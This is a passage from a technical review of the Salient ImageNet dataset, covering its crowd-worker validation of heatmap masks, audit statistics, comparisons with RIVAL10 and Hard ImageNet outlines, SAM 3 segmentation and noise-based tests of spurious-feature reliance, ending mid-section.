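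As a remedy, Singla and Feizi suggest choosing the cut-off separately for each feature. This involves comparing the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked photographs in a candidate set, and shrinking the set until both groups show the same thing. For the dataset itself, they used a cut-off of 65 for every feature, and the later check likewise used 260 for all of them.

The ranking also favours photographs in which the attribute is large, because $F_k$ is an average. For example, a lake that fills the frame tends to outrank a puddle.

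### The check on 65 photographs

To test the extension, Singla and Feizi ran another study on Mechanical Turk. For each of the 160 spurious features in their first 232 classes, they showed workers two panels of heatmaps, one for the five highest-ranked of the 65 photographs and one for the five lowest. Workers could answer that the two panels focused on the same thing, that they focused on different things, or that either panel was unclear. Five workers judged each feature, which passed if most of them chose "same", and 152 features (95 per cent) passed.

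Comparing only the two ends of the list reduces the number of masks to inspect. If the masks get steadily worse as the unit's value falls, the photographs ranked 61 to 65 have the worst ones, and if those still match the top five, the 55 in between should match too, although nobody looked at them.

The study left out the 1,000 core features, which make up 86 per cent of the pairs in the dataset. Singla and Feizi nevertheless say that their annotations in general extend extremely well to new photographs. It was right to check the spurious features first because they are the harder case, as the next study confirmed.

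### The check on 260 photographs

Singla and colleagues repeated the exercise for all 5,000 pairs, core and spurious, with a wider range and a more demanding task. For each pair, they took the five lowest-ranked of the 260 photographs and ten at random from the rest. They sorted these 15 by the unit's value and showed them with heatmaps in three panels of five.

Workers first checked each heatmap individually and marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel. If three heatmaps in a panel highlight water and two highlight the duck, workers should mark both duck heatmaps, since each differs from three others, but not the water heatmaps, which differ from only two. Workers then compared the panels with one another, as in the earlier study. Marking individual heatmaps is an improvement because a panel can look fine as a whole and still contain heatmaps that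 don't match the rest.

| | Pairs | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 154 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 83 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 237 | 95.26% |

The overall rate of 95 per cent mostly reflects core features, which make up seven eighths of the pairs. Spurious features failed almost four times as often, which matters because people want the dataset chiefly for its spurious regions. Because of this result, Singla and colleagues stopped using the spurious masks in their main measurements and instead treat everything outside the core mask as spurious.

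The fall from the earlier 95 per cent to 87 per cent here does not establish that spurious masks deteriorate between rank 65 and rank 260, because the pass rule may have been stricter this time. The main text of *Core Risk Minimization* describes a majority of the five workers, but its appendix gives the threshold as at least four, as do Moayeri and colleagues in their account of the same study. If each worker independently answered "same" with probability 0.81, a pair would pass a majority vote 95 per cent of the time but a four-out-of-five vote only 76 per cent of the time. The stricter rule, if it applied, could therefore explain the whole drop, and the masks may be no worse at rank 260 than at rank 65. If a majority was enough, the wider range or the extra panel is a more likely cause.

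The 237 pairs that failed are still in the dataset. Singla and colleagues build their test set from every labelled pair, so a user who wants only the pairs that passed has to filter out the failures.

### What a "same" answer establishes

A pair passes when its heatmaps are consistent with one another. This does not establish several other things that a user of the masks might want to know.

A mask can be consistent across images without covering the whole attribute. For example, a unit might highlight only the bill of every duck. Singla and colleagues noticed that core masks often leave out part of the object, so they expand each mask by 30 pixels in every direction before using it in measurements.

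Consistency also doesn't show that a mask leaves out everything except the intended feature. If the heatmaps always cover the water and the lower half of the duck, workers should answer "same". Singla and colleagues give an example of a spurious mask that focuses on the background but also covers much of the object. Measuring either kind of error requires comparing the mask with an outline of the object.

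The main text of each paper says the question was about the same visual attribute, but the appendices, in describing the questionnaire, refer to the same *object*. If a unit responds to the duck's head in its top photographs and to the tail further down, a worker asked about the attribute should answer "different", but one asked about the object could reasonably answer "same". If a unit drifts from water to reeds, the answer should be "different" under either wording. Part of the gap between core and spurious features may therefore come from the wording, since asking about the object makes "same" a more likely answer for core features.

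A subtler gap lies between the five photographs that earned the label and the 15 that workers compared. The labelling study used the five highest-ranked photographs that the robust model *assigned* to the class, while both validation studies used photographs that ImageNet *labels* with the class. These mostly overlap. But in the check on 260 photographs, the ten from the upper part of the list were a random draw from 255, and the chance that such a draw misses all of the top five is

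$$\binom{250}{10}\Big/\binom{255}{10} \approx 0.82.$$

For about four pairs in five, then, workers saw none of the photographs at the top of the list. They confirmed that the same thing was highlighted in all 15 photographs, but did not decide again whether it was part of the object, so applying the label to those photographs still relies on the assumption that the study was meant to test. The check on 65 photographs included the top five, which makes it better evidence on this point for the 160 features it covered. A unit is unlikely to respond to water in its top five photographs and consistently to something else in the next 255, so this gap probably makes few labels wrong, but asking the workers one more question would have settled the matter.

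A pass doesn't mean that someone checked every mask. Suppose that 20 of the upper 255 photographs have a mask on the wrong thing. A random sample of ten from the 255 would include none of those 20 about 44 per cent of the time. So a pair can easily pass with a fair number of bad masks, provided they aren't at the bottom of the list.

### How much of the dataset lies in the checked range

The name Salient ImageNet has covered datasets of several sizes. The original has 232 classes, with five units per class and 65 photographs per unit. This gives 75,400 masks on 52,521 different photographs, since one photograph can rank highly for several units. Salient ImageNet-1M applies the same method to all 1,000 classes to make a test set of 226,946 photographs, and puts the remaining 1,054,221 in a training set. Together, the two sets contain all 1,281,167 photographs in ImageNet's training data.

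The home page of the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* advertises 6,405,835 masks, exactly five for each of the 1,281,167 photographs. The site therefore offers a mask for every photograph and every labelled unit of its class, even when the unit responded only weakly. The validation study covered at most $5{,}000 \times 260 = 1{,}300{,}000$ of these masks.

| Masks | Number | Share of all masks |
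|---|---|---|
| On the website | 6,405,835 | 100% |
| Within the top 260 for their unit | 1,300,000 | 20.3% |
| Within the top 260, core, pair passed | 1,096,160 | 17.1% |
| Within the top 260, spurious, pair passed | 142,220 | 2.2% |
| Shown to workers in the check on 260 | 75,000 | 1.2% |

The "1M" in the name comes from the 1,096,160 core masks that Singla and colleagues call validated, meaning that workers approved a sample of masks from the same class-feature pair. These masks lie on 565,950 different photographs, so 56 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs have no validated core mask.

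Singla and colleagues warn that masks beyond the top 260 may not have the same quality, and Moayeri and colleagues write that masks for the other 80 per cent of a class may not be perfectly reliable. This understates the problem, at least for spurious features, because the scaling hides how weakly a unit responded. If the imaginary feeder unit were one of the five for "hummingbird", the site would offer a feeder mask for each of the 910 or so photographs without a feeder, and every mask would mark something else. Core masks should be more reliable far down the list, because nearly every photograph labelled "drake" contains a drake, even if the unit responds weakly because the head is small or turned away.

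All the unchecked masks are in the training set. The test set uses a mask only if the photograph is among the unit's top 65, so its 325,000 masks are all in the checked range, although 15,405 of them belong to pairs that failed. Because the top 65 for every unit go to the test set, the training set can contain only ranks 66 to 260 from the checked range. These make up at most 975,000 of its 5,271,105 masks, or 18 per cent. When Singla and colleagues train classifiers, they use the core masks of every training photograph, regardless of how strongly the units respond. They accept noisier masks to get a much larger training set. This may well be a good choice, but it means that classifiers are tested with better masks than they are trained with. Singla and colleagues point out that anyone who prefers cleaner masks can set a cut-off and discard those below it.

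### How people judge heatmaps

The validation rates also depend on how well crowd workers judge heatmaps, and studies of this are not very encouraging. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people ImageNet photographs with Grad-CAM heatmaps and asked whether the classifier's prediction seemed correct. They hid the class names so that participants had to use the heatmap. Participants believed 70.8 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 55.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who are given an explanation tend to assume the model is right.

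The studies of Salient ImageNet have no control comparable to the incorrect predictions. Neither paper reports showing workers panels from two different units to measure how often they would still answer "same", and the 95 per cent figure is hard to interpret without that rate.

Suppose that workers judge independently and accept a bad pair as often as Kim and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong prediction, with probability 0.552. A bad pair then passes a majority vote of five workers 60 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than asking one worker. If four of the five must accept it, it passes 26 per cent of the time. The real rates are probably lower, because comparing pictures is easier than guessing whether a hidden prediction is right, but the choice of pass rule could still matter more than anything else in the design.

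Kim and colleagues also tried a format that gives people less opportunity to just agree. They showed participants four heatmaps for the same photograph, each for a different class, and asked which class was correct. Participants chose correctly 51.2 per cent of the time when the classifier had been right and 30.0 per cent when it had been wrong. Guessing would give 25 per cent. An audit of masks could use this format by showing one photograph with the maps of four units and asking which map marks the water.

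In a variant of that task, participants also saw the photograph's true class, and accuracy fell from 51.2 to 49.2 per cent. That drop is well within chance, given 50 participants per study and scores that varied widely from person to person. Kim and colleagues suggest that a class name may lead people to favour heatmaps that locate the object well, whether or not these show what the classifier used. That possibility is a reason to hide labels from people who check masks, but mainly as a precaution.

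Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested something closer to understanding, namely whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers on new photographs. Participants first studied a few photographs with the classifier's answers, and some participants also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers on new photographs without heatmaps. In one experiment, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last of three training sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answer 84.1 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent for people who had seen none. In another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to separate kit foxes from red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped.

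Colin and colleagues think the difference is that a heatmap shows which region matters to the classifier but not which feature of that region. Snow is in a different place from the dog, so the location is enough to tell which of the two the classifier uses. If the ears are highlighted on both foxes, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, the heatmap methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar.

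This is fairly reassuring about the division into core and spurious, because people can judge location, such as whether a heatmap lies on the duck or on the water. It is less reassuring about the claim that all 260 masks show the same visual attribute, because a unit that responds to ripples in some photographs and to reflections in others would highlight water in all of them, and workers would be unlikely to notice the difference.

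Another group in the experiment saw uninformative maps, made by a method that marks eye-catching parts of a picture without using the classifier. This group predicted the husky classifier's behaviour slightly less well than people who saw no map. The comparison helps rule out the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention, and it takes little extra work to include.

A computed score may not be an adequate replacement for the human judges. Colin and colleagues found that a method's score on a deletion test was a poor predictor of how much the method helped people. Kim and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its heatmap located the object. Neither study asked people to check masks, so the results carry over only loosely, but they are a reason not to assume that people can use a map because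 it has a good automatic score.

### An audit that could fail

Someone who wants to use the 6.4 million masks can improve on the published checks with modest effort. The first step is to divide the masks into six strata, by label (core or spurious) and by rank (1 to 65, 66 to 260, and the rest), and sample each one separately. Sixty masks drawn at random from the whole dataset would include about 48 from beyond the top 260 and only one or two spurious masks from within it. The draw within each stratum should be random over all its masks, because the five lowest-ranked photographs of a pair are a good place to look for failures but can't give an average failure rate. An overall rate has to weight each stratum by its size.

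The questions should have yes or no answers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to grade several vague qualities on fine scales, since people differ greatly in how they score such qualities. For a spurious mask, suitable questions would be whether the photograph contains water, whether the brightest part of the mask lies on the water, and whether that part also covers the duck. The validation studies asked workers none of these directly, and the first question matters most for the lowest-ranked masks. Raters should work independently and not know the unit's value or the mask's rank.

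Suppose that raters find no failure among 60 random masks from one stratum. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting the chance to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

If none of the 60 masks checked in that stratum is bad, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all its masks are. With no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of masks checked. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299 masks without a failure.

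This assumes that raters recognise bad masks. If they catch only 44.8 per cent of them, the rate at which Kim and colleagues' participants recognised wrong predictions, the same perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent. The audit can measure the raters' detection rate by including masks known to be wrong, such as a mask from a different photograph. Without these, a perfect score may only show that the raters tend to approve whatever they are shown.

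Raters should also report how far they agreed, and with a measure that allows for chance. If two people each approve 95 per cent of masks at random, they agree on 90.5 per cent of them without looking at a single one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 92 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.16. Pass counts like those published for Salient ImageNet can't reveal whether workers agreed about *which* heatmaps were doubtful.

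The auditors should fix the pass rule before anyone looks at a mask. Otherwise they can too easily find reasons to discount a borderline failure, or stop sampling while the result is still good. Requiring no failures in 60 masks is simple, but a stratum in which 2 per cent of masks are bad, which most users would find acceptable, passes only 30 per cent of the time. Allowing up to four failures in 200 also supports the claim that fewer than 5 per cent of masks are bad, and it passes that stratum 63 per cent of the time.

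Six strata require 1,200 masks, or 3,600 judgements with three raters. At 45 seconds per judgement, the pace of the original labelling, the work would take 45 hours and cost \$540 at the \$12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid. These figures exclude the deliberately wrong masks.

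## Comparing heatmap masks with object outlines

Crowd workers can judge whether a mask looks right, but measuring how much of it lies on the object requires an outline of the object. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, a dataset they call RIVAL10, and scored Grad-CAM heatmaps against these outlines.

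### Three alignment scores

Let $m$ be 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $s$ be a heatmap with values from 0 to 1. The most common score, intersection over union (IoU), compares two regions with hard edges, so the heatmap first needs a threshold $\tau$. RIVAL10 uses 0.5. If $M$ is the set of object pixels and $H_\tau$ the set of pixels where $s$ is at least $\tau$, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H_\tau|}{|M \cup H_\tau|}.$$

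The score is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't touch. Saliency precision needs no threshold. It is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls on the object:

$$P = \frac{\sum s\,m}{\sum s}.$$

The third score subtracts the heatmap's mean value on the background from its mean value on the object:

$$D = \frac{\sum s\,m}{\sum m} - \frac{\sum s\,(1-m)}{\sum (1-m)}.$$

(The RIVAL10 paper prints two of these differently. Its IoU divides by the sum of the two areas without subtracting the overlap, which would make 0.5 the highest possible score, and it writes $D$ as a ratio. Both are probably slips, because the paper reports IoUs above 0.5 and calls $D$ a difference.)

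Suppose a photograph has only nine cells, the duck fills the four at the top left, and the heatmap is

$$s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Three heatmap cells have values of at least 0.5, and two of them are on the duck. The duck and these three cells together cover five cells, so the IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. The heatmap values add up to 3.2, of which 2.2 is on the duck, so the saliency precision is 0.69. The mean value is 0.55 on the duck and 0.2 off it, a difference of 0.35.

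A map with the same value everywhere would have a saliency precision of 0.44 here, because the duck fills four ninths of the picture. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the object's size. The difference in means is easier to interpret because it is 0 for any such map, whatever the object's size.

The best score to use depends on the mask. If a unit responds only to the duck's head, its mask might cover one of the duck's four cells and nothing else. This is a good core mask, and its saliency precision is 1, but its IoU is only 0.25. For a spurious mask, such as one for water, the ideal precision is 0, and any higher value is the fraction of the mask that lies on the duck.

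### The choice of threshold

Lowering the threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.3 adds a third duck cell to the highlighted region and raises the IoU from 0.4 to 0.6, although the heatmap hasn't changed. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that this effect had misled researchers for years.

Choe and colleagues studied weakly supervised object localization, in which a network learns from class labels alone and then has to locate the object. Researchers usually score it with the box test that Zhou and colleagues used for class activation maps, which counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5. Because these maps often cover only part of the object, later methods hid or erased parts of the training images to make the network use more of it. The reported gains were large. On a dataset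 of bird photographs, the published score, which also requires the right class, rose from 49.4 per cent for the original method to 62.3 per cent for one that Choe had helped to develop.

Many of these comparisons used one fixed threshold, often 0.2, for every method. A map that peaks on the duck's face and a map that spreads over its body have different best thresholds, so a fixed threshold can favour the second even if both could produce equally good boxes. Choe and colleagues retested the original method and five successors on three datasets with three networks. They chose each method's settings using the same small set of annotated photographs and scored it at its own best threshold. The original method averaged 63.8 per cent, and the best successor was 0.2 points better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces their results under a revised score, which puts the original method first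 at 61.2 and the nearest successor at 60.9.

The evaluation also included two baselines that help interpret any alignment score. On ImageNet, a round blob in the middle of every picture, made without any network, scored 52.5 per cent. Class activation maps scored 63.5 per cent, only 11 points more. A model trained directly on ten annotated photographs per class, the same ones the other methods used to choose settings, scored 66.3 per cent.

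Scoring each method at its best threshold is fair for comparing methods, but it overstates how well they would work in practice, because finding that threshold requires the test answers. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) found that choosing the threshold on separate photographs with human-drawn boxes lowered the accuracy of class activation maps by only about 0.2 points on ImageNet, so a few good boxes are enough to set a threshold. When the boxes came from Selective Search, an older algorithm that proposes regions automatically, accuracy fell from about 64 to 47 per cent.

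RIVAL10 fixes its IoU threshold at 0.5 for every model, so a difference in IoU between two models may partly reflect how peaked their heatmaps are. This is a good reason to also report the two threshold-free scores.

### What a low score means

In a photo of a duck on water, a heatmap that highlights only the water has an IoU of 0 with the duck's outline. The map is wrong if the classifier uses the duck, but if the classifier uses the water, the map is right and the low score is evidence of a spurious feature. The outline can't distinguish these cases because it contains no information about the classifier. A high score is ambiguous too, since a map that always highlights the centre would score well when the duck is centred, even if the classifier used only the water.

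Choe and colleagues prove that even a perfect map may not match the outline. Suppose a map gives every patch of a photograph the true probability that the photograph shows a duck, given what is in the patch. A threshold can separate the duck from the background only if every part of the duck is at least as strong a sign of a duck as every part of the background:

$$p(\text{duck} \mid f) \ge p(\text{duck} \mid b) \quad \text{for every object patch } f \text{ and background patch } b.$$

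Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck's feet, which appear in fewer photographs of ducks than water does. If the probability is 0.95 for a head, 0.7 for water and 0.5 for feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The map is already correct, so a better heatmap formula can't fix this. They suggest adding photographs of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks to the data.

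Interpreting a low score therefore requires other evidence, such as what the classifier does when the object is missing.

### RIVAL10

The photographs in RIVAL10 come from 20 ImageNet classes, merged in pairs into ten broader ones such as bird, ship and truck. Workers on Mechanical Turk first marked which of 18 attributes, such as a beak, wheels or floppy ears, each photograph showed. Of the 218 people who took the entrance test, 90 passed and 39 did the main work. Workers then took a second test, in which their outlines of five examples had to reach an average IoU of 0.7 with reference outlines. Those who passed outlined the objects and attributes, and averaged 0.745 on hidden checks during the work. This average is a useful benchmark for heatmaps, since we can't expect a coarse heatmap to match an outline better than trained people do.

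Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps aligned with objects about equally well, on average, across very different networks, even though adding noise to the object or the background revealed large differences between the networks. Heatmaps from robust ResNets aligned well with the objects, but of all the groups, these networks were the most sensitive to background noise relative to object noise. Salient ImageNet's masks come from a network of this type, so good alignment in its heatmaps would not show that the network relies mainly on objects.

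At the other extreme, the heatmaps of transformers trained with CLIP had almost the same mean value on the object as off it. These models may attend less to objects, but Grad-CAM has no standard form for transformers, so the heatmaps may simply be inaccurate.

Alignment varied much more between classes than between models. A person still had to look at photographs to find problems, but the scores helped narrow down which ones to check. When the researchers sorted photographs by the difference in means and looked at those with the lowest values, they found heatmaps on water and coasts in photographs of ships, and on twigs, branches and feeders in photographs of birds.

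The ranking of classes also depended on which score was used. Saliency recall takes the brightest pixels that together hold 75 per cent of a heatmap's total value, and measures how much of the object they cover. Birds and ships had comparatively high saliency recall. Moayeri and colleagues think this is because small objects tend to score higher on this measure, since a broad heatmap can easily cover them along with much of the background.

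Salient ImageNet relies on the assumption that a unit marks the same thing in many photographs of a class, and the attribute outlines allow a more direct test of this. For each unit of a robust ResNet-50, the researchers took the ten training photographs of a class that activated it most and measured how well its heatmaps matched the outline of each attribute. They picked the best-matching unit for each attribute and tested it on new photographs. The average IoU in this test was above 0.5 for floppy ears on dogs, and the unit for wheels on cars also did well.

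Comparing masks with object outlines gives better evidence than a worker's "same" answer because it measures overlap in pixels, but the cases are favourable, since the researchers chose the best unit for each attribute. They also found no strong relation between a unit's value and its IoU. The validation studies of Salient ImageNet were based on the assumption that masks get worse as the value falls, which seems to be wrong for ears and wheels, at least among photographs that contain the attribute.

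When the researchers looked at all photographs together, regardless of class, the selected units' values did not separate photographs with an attribute from those without it. This supports Singla and Feizi's decision to label class-feature pairs instead of giving each unit one meaning for the whole dataset.

### Hard ImageNet

Salient ImageNet has no core masks for 15 classes, because all five units in each were spurious. These classes are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline these objects in 19,097 training and 750 validation photographs. Workers qualified by outlining the object in one photograph from each class with an IoU of at least 0.65, and they averaged 0.76 on hidden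 checks. Five workers outlined the object in each validation photograph, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of them included it.

The researchers then used the outlines to remove the objects. They painted the object grey, painted the whole box around it grey, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. The results below are for two ImageNet networks, each with a new output layer for the 15 classes. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50.

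| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact photographs | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy with the object grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy with the box grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy with the box covered by background | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| IoU of Grad-CAM map and object | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The IoUs on Hard ImageNet are low, and every model tested had a higher IoU on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that the background matters more in Hard ImageNet. But the objects in Hard ImageNet are also much smaller, which alone lowers the IoU of a coarse map. If a hockey puck fills half of one grid cell and the heatmap marks exactly that cell, the IoU is only 0.5. Some of the gap between the datasets may therefore come from the size of the grid cells.

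The removal test is stronger evidence. Random guessing among 15 classes would be right about 7 per cent of the time, so the networks can usually identify the class from what is left. The test could be too easy because the networks have to choose one of the 15 classes and can't answer "none", and a snowy slope without skis still resembles "ski" more than "snorkel". However, the original DeiT, which chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, also gave the missing object's class more than half the time under all three kinds of removal. The grey silhouette may reveal some objects by their shape, but covering the box hides that shape.

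The test shows that the background is often sufficient, but not that the networks ignore the object when it is there.

Alignment scores and removal tests can also give conflicting results about whether a network has improved. Moayeri and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's output layer in two ways meant to reduce its reliance on the background. The first raised the IoU from 0.184 to 0.204, but accuracy with the object grey stayed about the same, at 76.2 per cent. The second left the IoU at 0.184 but lowered that accuracy to 73.5 per cent, as intended. All the versions were tested on the same photographs, so object size can't explain the conflict. A higher alignment score is therefore weak evidence that retraining has reduced a network's reliance on the background.

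Small objects may lead networks to rely on the background. In most of the 15 classes, the object is small, off centre or next to something easier to recognise, such as the keys above a space bar. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, looked for the same pattern across all of ImageNet. They removed the objects, filled the gaps with plausible background, and measured how often a network still predicted the original class. This happened somewhat more often in classes with smaller and less central objects, though the correlation was weak.

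### Outlines from segmentation models

RIVAL10's workers earned \$0.10 per outline, so one outline for every ImageNet training photograph would cost about \$128,000. Segmentation models can draw outlines at far lower cost. The first two versions of Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) mainly outline whatever a user marks with a click or a box. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything in the picture that matches it.

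People checked many of the masks used to train SAM 3. One AI model proposed phrases for each picture, and another proposed the masks. Annotators accepted or rejected each mask based on its quality and whether it fitted the phrase. They then checked whether any matching object lacked a mask, and other annotators corrected the masks for pictures that failed. After about 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs, the researchers trained language models on the annotators' decisions and gave them the easier checks, which roughly doubled the speed of annotation. A check for missing objects would be worth adding to an audit of heatmap masks, since workers who see only what a mask highlights may not notice what it leaves out.

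SAM 3 is much better than earlier models but still behind people. The main test multiplies a score for recognising whether a phrase applies to a picture by a score for outlining the objects when it does. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for people. On outlining alone, SAM 3 scored 65.9 and people 77.0. That comparison is more relevant to ImageNet, where each picture already has a label for what it should contain. The researchers had to allow several correct answers because phrases are ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. An ImageNet project would face the same ambiguity and would need a rule for each class.

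The SAM 3.1 update followed in March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that it handles up to 16 objects in one pass and roughly doubles the speed on video, which makes little difference for labelling still photographs.

*TAG* (2026), a paper on adapting SAM 3 to new datasets, finds that the model usually outlines objects accurately, and that most of its errors come from assigning a whole object to a similar category or missing it. Giving the model the categories present in an image helped, and ImageNet's labels provide this information for the main object.

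Small objects and unusual terms are harder to segment. In aerial photographs, *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports an average precision of 6.8 out of 100 for small vehicles and 4.0 for harbours, whose edges are hard to define. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) found that SAM 3 returned no mask for "iris" or "sclera". These images differ from typical ImageNet photographs, but the failure on eye parts still matters because many core features are also object parts with specialised names.

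Fatima and colleagues had a similar problem with the first SAM on ImageNet itself. They cut objects out of photographs, shrank them and pasted them onto backgrounds that no longer contained the original object. When the largest objects were centred on their own backgrounds, ResNet-50 recognised 72.4 per cent of those cut out along human-drawn boxes, but 55.2 per cent of those cut out along SAM's outlines. They attribute the drop mainly to inaccurate masks of small, thin objects such as insects, and they kept the human boxes. The drop probably overstates SAM's errors, because a box also includes some of the object's surroundings, which may help the classifier.

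Hard ImageNet has many thin and small objects, such as skis, balance beams and hockey pucks, so automatic outlines may be least reliable for the classes where they are most needed. The dataset's 750 validation outlines, each based on five people's work, would be a good test of a newer model before anyone used it on the rest of ImageNet.

Even a perfect outline shows where the object is but not which parts of the image a network responds to. An outline of a drake also treats everything outside it as one region, so it can't separate the water from the reeds. SAM 3 could outline the water in every photograph of a drake, but only after a person or a heatmap had indicated that the network might respond to water.

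The two methods therefore work well together. A unit's heatmap can reveal the feature, a person can name it, and a segmentation model can outline it more precisely than the heatmap's 7 by 7 grid. SAM 3 also estimates whether the named thing is in the picture, which could remove many of the masks that Salient ImageNet places on photographs without the feature. This works only for features that a short noun phrase can describe, so the heatmap would still be needed for a unit that responds to blur or to a camera angle.

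## Measuring a classifier's reliance on each region by adding noise

To test whether a classifier uses the water around a drake, researchers damage the water in the photograph, leave the duck alone and count the new mistakes. Singla and Feizi do the damage with random noise. If $x$ is the photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the soft mask, the altered photograph is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

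Each entry of $z$ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A pixel where the mask is 1 gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a pixel where it is 0.2 gets a fifth of that, and a pixel where it is 0 doesn't change. Most of the published results use $\sigma = 0.25$, which is about 64 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. At this level the photograph looks grainy, but its content is still visible.

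The test gives two scores, each named after the part of the image left without noise. Core accuracy is measured with noise outside the core, and spurious accuracy with noise on the core. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

### Noise or a black patch

Singla and Feizi decided against painting the water black, which would remove it more thoroughly, because a network may fail just because the black patch is unfamiliar. Deletion tests have the same problem. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushes a network's predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it worse at using the rest of the picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces an example from that paper, in which a ResNet-50 is given a photograph of a flatworm with parts removed. Whether the missing parts were important, unimportant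 or random, the network predicted a wrong class, such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of holes.

Noise also tolerates inaccurate masks. If a water mask spills onto the duck, a black patch deletes part of the duck, while noise only makes it grainy. This is a strong argument for masks that come from a 7 by 7 grid. (Noise also occurs in real cameras, though rarely in the shape of a lake.)

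The drawback is that adding noise doesn't remove the water. The test measures how well a classifier copes with noise on the water, so a classifier that tolerates noise may show a small drop even if it relies heavily on the water.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, replace the region with noise instead of adding noise to it. With a mask $M$ that is 1 on the part to keep, they compute

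$$x' = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot N,$$

where $N$ is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph. This removes the content, so it can test whether the part that remains is enough for the right answer. They also train their classifier on masked images, so it has a chance to get used to them. That isn't possible when the aim is to test an existing classifier as it stands.

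### The first results

Singla and Feizi first tested one feature at a time on a standard ResNet-50. They added noise to each feature in the 65 photographs of the class that activated it most. On drakes, which the network classified correctly 95.4 per cent of the time, noise on either of the two spurious features lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, or 27 more mistakes in 65 photographs. Noise on any of the three core features lowered it by at most 4.6 points, or 3 more mistakes.

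One of the two spurious features is unit 925, which probably responds to water. The same unit is spurious for several other animals, and noise on its region had very different effects:

| Class | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 |
| Hippopotamus | 27.7 |
| Black swan | 4.6 |
| American coot | 3.1 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 3.1 |

Photographs of swans and coots also show water, so the presence of water in a class's images is a poor indicator of whether the network relies on it.

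In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. That count probably exaggerates the problem, because a class has up to six pairs of spurious and core features and only one pair has to show this gap. A class can therefore be counted even if noise on its other core features lowers accuracy a lot.

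For the overall comparison, Singla and Feizi combined all the spurious masks of a photograph into one by taking the highest value at each pixel, and did the same for the core masks. They then tested ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7 at several noise levels. This time, all four networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious regions as from noise on the core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that these networks do not differentiate between the two, which they say is to be expected because ordinary training includes no information about which regions belong to the object.

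### The amount of noise depends on the mask

A larger mask adds more noise to the image. If one mask covers 40 per cent of a photograph and another covers 10 per cent, the same $\sigma$ changes four times as many pixels, and the Euclidean length of the total change is twice as large. Water usually takes up more room than a duck's head. In the drake test, the average length of the noise was 47 and 55 for the two spurious features but 29 to 37 for the core features, so the larger drops might just reflect more noise.

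Singla and Feizi anticipated this objection. For 15 classes they compared features at a similar total amount of noise, where necessary by raising $\sigma$ on the core feature. They report similar trends, but the individual results are more mixed. These are drops in accuracy, in points, for seven of the classes:

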